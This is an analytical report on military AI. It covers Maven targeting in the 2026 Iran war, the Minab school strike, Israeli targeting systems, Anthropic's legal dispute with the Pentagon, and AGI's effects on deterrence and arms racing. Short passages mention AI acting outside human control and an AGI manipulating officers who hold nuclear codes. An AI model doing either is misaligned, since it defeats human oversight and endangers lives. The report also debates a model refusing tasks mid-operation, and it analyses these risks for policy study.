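The U.S. military's main AI platform for targeting is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws on demonstrations, company documents and interviews to explain the system. A strike goes through roughly these steps:

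1. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024, the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.
2. Computer-vision models look for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst checks the model's labels.
4. A language model can look for patterns in thousands of these detections, answer the analyst's questions and suggest what the enemy intends.
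5. For a chosen target, the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
6. A person picks one and orders the strike.
7. Drones or satellites show the result.

Klare (2026) adds in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven can then review damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes. Officers can ask for particular kinds of targets, such as radar stations or communications nodes, ranked by importance. Maven therefore supports every step of the kill chain on one screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

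People make decisions at several points, but they do not always answer the same question. For example, an analyst may confirm that a yellow box contains a building without confirming that the building is still a barracks.

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimated that it had about 80,000 a year later, assuming that the number kept doubling every six months, as Palantir claims. In March 2026, the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a permanently budgeted programme.

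In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. This is strong evidence that the software saves labour, but an exercise does not show how many of the targets would have been mistakes in a real war.

### Tracing the figures from Iran

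The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In his Small Wars Journal essay, Lacey writes that Maven and Anthropic's language model Claude made it possible to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

The number comes from official statements. Klare cites a White House accounting of 8 April, which listed more than 13,000 targets, including over 2,000 for command and control, 1,500 for air defence and 1,450 in industry. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* quotes Stanley saying that the military used Maven to conduct strike missions against "13,000 targets in 38 days". Both sources count targets, while Lacey counts strikes, and one target can need several.

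These statements confirm that Maven was part of the campaign, but not that the campaign would have been impossible without it. The Gulf War coalition carried out 42,000 strikes in about six weeks with far more primitive software. The coalition used many more people to plan them, so AI may have replaced a large staff without making the bombing any heavier. CSIS calls the more than 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not say which earlier campaign it used for comparison.

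Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of how Maven was used but did provide usage figures. Classified use rose 89 percent from one month to the next. At one point users consumed about 20 billion tokens in a day, roughly as much as 80,000 people who each use AI heavily for work such as coding. Those tokens could include anything from target lists to meeting summaries.

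Lacey's figures for speed are harder to confirm. He credits Maven with making targeting five times as fast and Claude with another tenfold increase. CSIS instead credits computer vision with a tenfold increase and language models with a fivefold one, and traces the figures to an anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Lacey gives no source and may have reversed the same figures. Neither Lacey nor CSIS explains what the official measured. The best statement on the record is vaguer. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI can turn work that took hours or even days into seconds, though DefenseScoop noted that he did not name any systems.

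If the two gains multiply, targeting became 50 times as fast. That would probably require people to spend less time analysing data as well as less time gathering it. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, recalled that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. At that ratio, software that gathered all the data instantly would cut a 100-hour job to 3 hours, making it about 33 times as fast. To be 50 times as fast, staff would have to finish the job in 2 hours. Some of the extra saving could come from software that does part of the analysis well, but some could come from people checking less.

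### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other reports put the death toll as high as 175. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told reporters anonymously that many small failures had led to the strike.

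The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, summarizing a Bloomberg investigation, explains how the school stayed on the target list. By about 2017, commercial satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound. Images from the next year showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. An American analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

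The government's order for an overwhelming first attack left staff little time to finalize targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped them reduce much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command expected the system to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians, and none of their members reviewed the site.

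Officials first described the strike as human error. In March they told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. By September, those involved in the investigation were listing overreliance on AI among the causes. Both accounts can be true, because people had left the database out of date and others then trusted software to catch the mistake. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike it added a feature to Maven that looks for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the matter said the feature had already found some anomalies.

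Outdated intelligence caused similar disasters long before Maven. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because targeting staff had relied on old maps. But faster targeting increases the number of mistakes even if the error rate stays the same. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, 13 of 13,000 targets would be wrong.

The officials' account of Minab is evidence against CSIS's claim that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", at least for the way Central Command used the system. It also weakens the argument that war leaves no time for people to check targets, because the school was in a fixed location and the United States chose when to attack. If checking recent images took half an hour per target, five people working ten hours a day could have checked the first 1,000 targets in ten days.

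The investigation began in March. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. By late September, the officials said, the main investigation had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had not released it or publicly accepted responsibility. The same month, a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission's findings are not binding, and the White House dismissed them.

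### Israel, Ukraine and China

Israel has used AI to produce targets in Gaza since at least 2021. Its Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that in the 2021 war such a system produced 100 new targets a day, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year.

Lavender, another Israeli system, rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. In April 2024, the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. According to those interviewed, officers knew from a sample that about one in ten identifications was wrong, and they often spent only about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military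 denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

Lacey writes that Lavender was so efficient that commanders had only 20 seconds to decide, but in the magazines' account, the officers described a review that had become a formality, not one they had to rush because of the system's speed. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 people would take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, a large but manageable task for an intelligence service. If the one-in-ten error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

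Ukraine is a better test of whether such software works against a strong enemy, because Russia jams Ukrainian drones, hides its own equipment and adapts. The Ukrainian military's Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites and troops on a shared map. Another system, Avengers, uses AI to search video. Reuters reported in December 2024 that the defence ministry credited Avengers with spotting 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. This figure counts detections, so it can include the same tank several times, and it is weak evidence of how well Ukrainian staffs use the information.

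Most public evidence about China concerns organization and display. Wang and colleagues report that the PLA created an Information Support Force in April 2024 to build and run its networks. In June 2025 it gave the force its own engineering university, with courses in subjects such as big data and data links. A military parade that September included unmanned systems that state media described as highly intelligent. The People's Daily also listed marching simulations and equipment-tracking software among the uses of AI at the parade. None of this shows that a Chinese commander has used AI to plan or direct an operation, though the PLA could be keeping such use secret.

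### From targets to a campaign

Supplying targets faster speeds up only one part of planning a campaign. When Stanley says that Maven goes from identifying a target to producing a "course of action", he means a plan for striking that target, including which unit should attack and with which weapon. A theatre commander's course of action covers weeks of fighting by many units. It has to set out what to attack first, what to hold in reserve, how the enemy will probably respond and what the situation should be at the end.

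Suppose Maven correctly finds 100 bridges and matches a missile to each. A campaign planner might leave 90 standing because the army will need them later, or because destroying ten is enough to stop the enemy's supplies. To make that choice, the planner has to know how the bridges affect the whole system and what the commander wants to do next.

Supplies were a weak point in the Iran war. In September 2026, Stanley said the war had shown that the US needed a clearer picture of its munitions stock, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. He said Maven was expanding from targeting into logistics, readiness, simulation and force positioning. These additions would bring it closer to campaign planning, but keeping an exact count of the remaining missiles is harder to automate than finding 1,000 targets in a day.

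Thunderforge is the main American attempt to bring AI agents into planning for a whole theatre. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, chose Scale AI to lead the project in March 2025, with Microsoft and Anduril as partners. The agents are supposed to help staffs draft plans, which would then be tested in simulations and wargames. The project was to begin with the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any comparison between plans made with Thunderforge and those of an ordinary staff, so the project shows that the military wants AI help with planning but does not yet show how well AI can provide it.

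Public evidence therefore gets thinner as the work moves from single targets towards the purpose of a war:

| Task | Public evidence of AI use by the U.S. military, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding and ranking targets | Officials confirm heavy use in Iran |
| Matching weapons to targets | Officials describe its use in Iran |
| Tracking supplies and readiness | Maven was expanding into this in September 2026 |
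| Writing and testing a theatre plan | Thunderforge is a prototype without published results |
| Choosing aims and deciding when to stop | None |

The Pentagon also has far more AI agents than the table might suggest, but most seem to do office work. It launched its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and later added models from OpenAI and xAI. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that 1.2 million people had used it by April 2026. During the war with Iran, the Pentagon deployed 100,000 agents made with the platform, partly because many employees had left. The official who gave this figure cited the example of a team that used AI to write a report for Congress. Other uses include listing the tasks agreed in a meeting. Less paperwork gives staff more time to plan, but these agents are very different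 from the planning agents in the proposals for agentic warfare.

Even without secrecy, the quality of the American plans would be hard to judge from the Iran campaign. A mediocre plan can succeed if the enemy cannot stop the bombers, and an unrealistic political aim can make a good plan fail. The more than 2,000 command-and-control targets suggest that planners tried to disable Iran's operational system. Analysts would need Iranian records of which orders failed to arrive, and why, to know whether the planners chose the right targets.

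### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

When the war began, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude it was using in Maven. Claude had been the first advanced commercial model on classified networks, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, announced in November 2024. While renegotiating a July 2025 contract, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop restrictions that the Pentagon had previously accepted, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

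The government responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The defence secretary made the formal determination on 3 March 2026, under two different laws, while American forces were using the model against Iran. Anthropic sued, and the two laws led to opposite results:

- In August, a federal district court in California ruled against the government. The law in that case requires a bad motive, and the court found that Anthropic had none.
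- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the government under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court required only that the Pentagon's decision be reasonable. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. The Pentagon feared that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during fighting. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought this law also required a bad motive.

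The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and forbid contractors from using it in defence work, but it doesn't ban the model from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request appears to have still been pending in early December.

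Both sides have a valid concern. A commander can't safely build a plan around software that may refuse a task halfway through. But a model that accepts every order removes a safeguard against unlawful ones, and "any lawful use" lets the government decide what is lawful. The stakes would be higher with an AGI, since its refusal could stop a whole campaign and its compliance could let an unlawful one proceed.

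The dispute also exposed the weakness of relying on a shared component. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI company and could not easily switch on another model in classified systems. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. Replacing a model can also affect planning, because models given the same scenario differ in how readily they escalate and how many civilian targets they choose. Staff would also have to learn to spot the new model's mistakes.

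### Official preparations for AGI

On 13 November 2026, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is responsible for Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office. The new name follows a September executive order that changed the official wording. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one, so the name does not mean that the Pentagon has a superintelligent system. The office's programmes and contracts continue unchanged. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps had already told its personnel to use the new term. Readers of Pentagon documents from late 2026 therefore have to check whether "super intelligence" refers to a future system or to software that has been in use for years.

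The more substantial preparation is the AI Futures Steering Committee, the Pentagon committee on AGI mentioned earlier. The U.S. Congress required the Pentagon to set it up by 1 April 2026, with the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in charge. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. They must meet at least every three months, and their main tasks are to:

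- write a policy for adopting and controlling AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing it and how they might use it
- study how it would affect commanders
- develop defences against an enemy that has it.

These are sensible questions, and the seniority of the committee's members suggests that Congress wanted the answers to influence budgets and doctrine. In March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary about the committee's importance for competition with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). But by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published anything about the committee's meetings or findings. The committee may be working in secret, or it may have done little.

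The law requires the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part of the committee's January 2027 report, but the most useful material, such as estimates of China's progress, could be in a classified annex. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027. If AGI arrives after that, as many forecasters expect, Congress will have to renew the mandate or give the work to someone else.

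## What AGI could do to deterrence, first strikes and arms racing

Governments could go to war over AGI before anyone has used it in battle, or even built it. A state that expects its rival to become much stronger may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. AGI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, known as second-strike capability. No such crisis has happened, so strategists' conclusions depend on their assumptions about what states want and fear, and on what they infer from the history of nuclear weapons.

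### Mitre and Predd's five problems

In his Senate testimony, Mitre described five security problems that he and his RAND colleague Joel Predd had identified. In RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025), Chase and Marcellino then judged which way each problem would push the United States and China.

| Problem | What AGI might do | American and Chinese incentives |
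|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Give one country a sudden, decisive weapon | Competition, conflict and cooperation |
| Systemic shifts | Change the balance of power, for example by favouring hiders over finders | Competition and cooperation |
| Empowered nonexperts | Help untrained people build weapons of mass destruction | Cooperation |
| Artificial entities | Act independently, outside human control | Cooperation |
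| Instability | Raise the risk of war while countries race to build it | Cooperation and competition |

Wonder weapons, systemic shifts and instability affect war plans most directly. The other two problems mainly concern terrorism and the control of AI. However, a military AGI that had escaped control would also make a crisis more confusing, because its victims could not tell whether a government had ordered its attacks.

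States may not cooperate against AI that acts on its own, even though Chase and Marcellino see only reasons for them to do so. At talks in Geneva in 2024, American officials raised the danger of runaway AI, but Chinese delegates treated it as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations, with American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign-policy officials.

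### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

A state may attack to stop a rival from developing a technology that would shift the balance of power, as Trager (2024) notes in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why negotiation can fail to prevent such a war. The rival could promise generous terms, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it was stronger.

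Suppose Blue and Red dispute a prize worth 100, such as control of a region. Blue has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today, and a war would cost each side 10. For Blue, a war now is worth:

60 − 10 = 50

If there is no war, the two sides divide the prize. Let the period before Red gets AGI count for 20 percent of the total value, and the period afterwards for 80 percent. The best Red can do today is to let Blue have everything. Later, Red will never leave Blue so much that Red would do better by fighting. If Blue's odds fall to 30 percent, Red could expect 70 − 10 = 60 from a war, so it will leave Blue at most 40. If they fall to 20 percent, Red could expect 70 and will leave at most 30. The most that peace can be worth to Blue is therefore:

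odds fall to 30%: (0.2 × 100) + (0.8 × 40) = 52

odds fall to 20%: (0.2 × 100) + (0.8 × 30) = 44

In the first case, peace can be worth more to Blue than the 50 it expects from war, so a deal is possible. The deal is fragile because Red must hand over at least 90 of the 100 today and later leave Blue the full 40. In the second case, no deal is good enough for Blue, so it attacks. The two sides lose 20 between them in the war, although neither has misjudged anything.

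The calculation assumes that both sides know the odds, that Red cannot commit to being generous later, and that a war settles the dispute for good. It also leaves out nuclear weapons. Each assumption is doubtful for AGI.

In practice, Blue would not know how far its odds would fall. If AGI made no military difference, Blue's odds would stay at 60 percent and peace could be worth up to 76. Given that possibility, attacking would make sense only if Blue were more than 81 percent sure that its odds would fall to 20 percent, and few governments could be that confident about a technology nobody has built.

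A war might not stop Red, either. Bombing its data centres could delay its AGI by a year or two and leave Blue facing an angrier rival. Nuclear weapons change the result most. If Blue sees even a 1 percent chance that the war will lead to a nuclear exchange, with a loss of 1,000, the expected value of war falls by 10 to 40, which is less than the 44 that even the bad peace is worth.

These points make preventive war over AGI unlikely, but governments act on what they believe AGI will do. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the RAND analyst Karl Mueller argues that expectations about AGI matter more for stability than its real effects. He advises the country leading the race not to oversell what AGI would do for its military.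 The U.S. government would find that hard, because AI companies make large claims to attract investment and get more attention than the government does.

Mueller also thinks China might not want to attack. Its leaders might let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results, expecting to make better use of them. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider how a state might instead be tempted to fight to secure AGI's advantages for itself. A country that already had AGI might attack to remain the only one.

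### Could AGI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

How far a state's odds could fall depends largely on whether it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI is unlikely to change this. To remove the danger of retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards.

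#### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines survive because the ocean is large and hard to see through, and mobile missiles survive because their crews keep moving them. An AGI could make both easier to find, and no law of physics rules this out. It might pick out a submarine from faint signals spread across thousands of underwater microphones, direct small drones to follow it, and learn the habits of missile crews from their fuel deliveries and the roads they use.

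A disarming first strike is difficult because the attacker has to find almost all of the enemy's nuclear forces at once. Suppose the enemy has 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one submarine or launcher survives is about two in three (1 − 0.99¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.67). If the attacker has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each, it is still about one in ten.

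A leader would not know these figures anyway, because nobody can rehearse such an attack. An AGI could simulate it, but the simulation would rest on guesses about how thousands of sensors, missiles and people would perform on the day. Fearon doubts that anyone could tell a good estimate of success from a misleading one. He also cites an argument that combining the sensor data may be computationally intractable. The physical limits on what sensors can observe, discussed earlier, are a stronger reason for doubt.

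The defender can also add decoys, keep bombers in the air and choose patrol routes at random, so that no amount of intelligence will predict them. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies cannot follow.

Small nuclear forces are more vulnerable. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers has an 82 percent chance of destroying them all. AGI would therefore probably put a state that has only a few missiles at risk long before Russia or the United States. China's force is between these in size and is growing. In 2023 the Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

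#### Attacking the command system

An attacker could try to stop the order to fire nuclear weapons instead of finding the weapons themselves. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack so complete that the victim cannot retaliate in kind. An attack on nuclear command would apply systemic warfare to the most dangerous target, leaving the missiles intact but the victim unable to launch them.

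Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the operators recovered. Defenders can cut nuclear systems off from outside networks and confirm orders with random codes printed on paper. Both help, but neither protects completely. Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that damaged Iranian centrifuges, reached a plant that had no internet connection. Fearon also concedes he has no answer to an AGI that could blackmail or manipulate the officers who handle the codes, though he thinks such an AGI would create bigger problems.

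#### Missile defence

A defence that stops 99 percent of warheads would be far better than any that exists, but it would have only a 13 percent chance of stopping all the warheads in an attack of 200 (0.99²⁰⁰). The attacker could also add decoys or use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. It could avoid missiles by smuggling a weapon into a port, as people already smuggle drugs.

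Fearon treats a disarming strike and a missile defence separately, but an attacker could combine them. Suppose a first strike destroys 95 percent of 200 warheads and the defence has a 95 percent chance of stopping each of the remaining ten. The attacker then has about a 60 percent chance of suffering no nuclear explosion (0.95¹⁰), although either measure alone would almost certainly fail to prevent one. A 40 percent chance of losing at least one city would still deter nearly any leader in peacetime. But AGI could weaken deterrence considerably without perfecting either technology.

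Countermeasures that restore a state's deterrent may make it safer from attack but also more exposed to accidents. If a state fears that the enemy could take over its missiles in flight, it can program them in advance and accept no further signals, but then it cannot call them back. Weapons hidden near enemy ports could fall into the wrong hands. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because of concern about American missile defences.

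Countermeasures also take time. Software can improve in weeks, while a navy needs years to build a submarine. Fearon's argument is most convincing over a decade, when each side can adapt to the other, and less reassuring about the first months after an unexpected breakthrough.

### Striking first in a crisis

Fearon thinks a planned nuclear attack in peacetime is unlikely and worries more about mutual fear during a crisis. Suppose a leader expects to lose two cities after striking first and ten if the enemy strikes first. In calm times the leader sees almost no chance of an enemy attack, so waiting is better. But if the leader thinks an enemy attack is more than 20 percent likely, waiting has an expected loss of more than two cities (0.2 × 10 = 2), so striking first has the lower expected loss. If AGI reduced the average loss after striking first from two cities to half a city, the threshold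 would fall to 5 percent.

Both leaders face this temptation, which the *PLA Daily* article warned about. Each knows that the other may be making the same calculation, and so thinks the danger is greater. AGI could therefore make a crisis less stable without giving anyone a reliable way to win.

A campaign against an enemy's operational system could accidentally set off this reaction. Satellites, radars and command posts that direct conventional forces may also warn of a nuclear attack or carry nuclear orders. If Blue's AGI disables them to protect its aircraft, Red may conclude that Blue is about to attack its nuclear forces. An AGI told only to break the kill chain would have no reason to avoid those targets unless someone had marked them off-limits or it understood the danger itself.

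The effect on conventional war is less clear. Better targeting could help China disable American bases and ships in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But Fearon expects AGI to favour defenders on land, because attacking troops must cross open ground under fire from more accurate weapons. Cyberattacks might also make leaders more cautious, because a general who suspects the enemy has penetrated the army's networks can't be confident that a complicated attack will work.

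### Inventing AGI or adopting it

Preventive war makes most sense if the first country to build AGI gains a large advantage at once. Mitre disputes that premise, drawing on *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a 2010 book by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, to argue that militaries have usually gained more from adopting a technology well than from inventing it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies were using carriers more effectively.

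*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, likewise says that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A country would have to find valuable tasks for it and do them at a lower cost than by other means. Fearon gives the example of an AGI with a brilliant idea for a drone swarm. People would still have to build the factories and train the units, and officials would have to settle thousands of small disputes about money and authority.

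Suppose the United States reaches AGI six months before China, but needs three years to build it into its forces while China needs two. China would field it 30 months after the American breakthrough, and the United States after 36. The order reverses for a cyberweapon, which needs no factory. If the United States took two months to put one into use and China took one, the United States would have it after two months and China after seven. A lead in invention is therefore worth most for software weapons, including those used in the decisive cyberattack that Mitre describes.

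AGI might also speed up its own adoption. It could write the code that connects old weapons, plan the factories and train the soldiers. That would shorten the delay that Horowitz's argument depends on, though AGI could not speed up physical processes such as the hardening of steel, or force a navy to give up ships it wants to keep. History is a good reason to doubt that AGI would bring immediate dominance in tanks and ships, but it is a weaker guide to cyberwarfare.

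Although CNAS rejects the idea that AGI would automatically bring dominance, it wants American officials to rehearse possible interventions against a Chinese AGI project in a scenario exercise. The exercise could show officials how badly an intervention might go, but Chinese officials who learned of it could read it as preparation for an attack.

### Is a slow race safer than a fast one?

Political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in her and her colleagues' collection that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI. A faster race could be safer if governments could see each other's progress, for instance through published test results and how much computing power companies use. Kreps also expects AGI to help governments predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, so fewer crises would result from misunderstandings.

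The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed itself is the problem. Companies used to hold back some new models for months, but now they often give outside testers only days or weeks. Three leading AI companies' policies let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage expects governments in a race to cut corners too, with more serious consequences.

Brundage has better evidence than Kreps about how competitors behave today. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which a country racing for military advantage has good reason to avoid. Better forecasts would help prevent wars that begin with a mistake, but in the example of Blue and Red, Blue attacks because it correctly predicts its own decline. An AGI that removed Blue's doubts would make that attack more likely.

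A simple game shows why the race to AGI is hard to slow. Suppose two countries each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. Abraham, Kavner and Moon use a game of this type in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, where incentives favour acceleration until the countries have some way to coordinate. In the example, inspections could help them coordinate. If inspectors had a better than even chance of catching a country that raced alone, and the penalty was 2, racing alone would be worth less on average than the 3 each country gets when both slow down.

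The game is based on the assumption that winning the race is worthwhile. If each country also feared losing control of its own AGI, the reward for racing would shrink, and slowing down might be sensible even without inspections.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then led Scale AI, argue that rival states could restrain each other by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that builds a superintelligence puts its rivals in danger, either from the system if the state loses control of it or from the state itself if it keeps control. The rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects this may decide not to try.

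*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from measures such as cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supplies. It cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber operations against the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. These cases show that states do sabotage dangerous research, but they are weak evidence for a stable balance between the United States and China, because none involved two great nuclear powers and North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

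Critics doubt that the threat is credible. A RAND analyst argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A smaller attack might achieve little. If a company needs 100 days to train a model and sabotage destroys 30 percent of its computers, training takes about 143 days (100 ÷ 0.7). The attacker gains about six weeks and would soon have to strike again, when the target is better protected.

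Detection is also difficult. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its computers are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. A new algorithm might achieve the same result with fewer computers. The RAND analyst adds that there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that waited for proof might find that the project had already succeeded, but attacking on weak evidence could start a war over an ordinary commercial product.

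Retaliation would be hard to limit. Mueller points out that a state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI industry in order to damage the leader's. The leader would then have to threaten something worse than a matching attack, and the rival might not believe the threat. If sabotage stayed secret, a state might not know whom to punish, or might mistake an accident for an attack.

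*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that MAIM could cause escalation. The threat could work only if governments shared certain beliefs about AI and sabotage, and there would always be a risk that someone failed to understand it. Better chips and algorithms would probably make the arrangement temporary. But the paper finds that racing also raises the risk of escalation, so rejecting MAIM does not remove the danger.

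The sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe may happen whether or not anyone endorses it. Governments have sabotaged dangerous research before, so occasional sabotage seems quite likely, but relying on it to keep the peace would be risky. Shared dangers might give rivals a reason to cooperate instead. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and concludes that cooperation could become possible once the players account for growing risks such as misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.

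### What governments have agreed

#### Nuclear decisions

In November 2024, Xi and then-President Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement rules out the simplest danger, a machine that launches by itself, but doesn't cover software that detects an attack or recommends a response. A president could therefore keep full control of the decision while relying on a false warning. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) says that a false intelligence report written by AI nearly caused a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026.

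Wider nuclear limits look unlikely for now. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. At a summit that November, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders repeated that nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised to discuss nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

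#### Crisis channels

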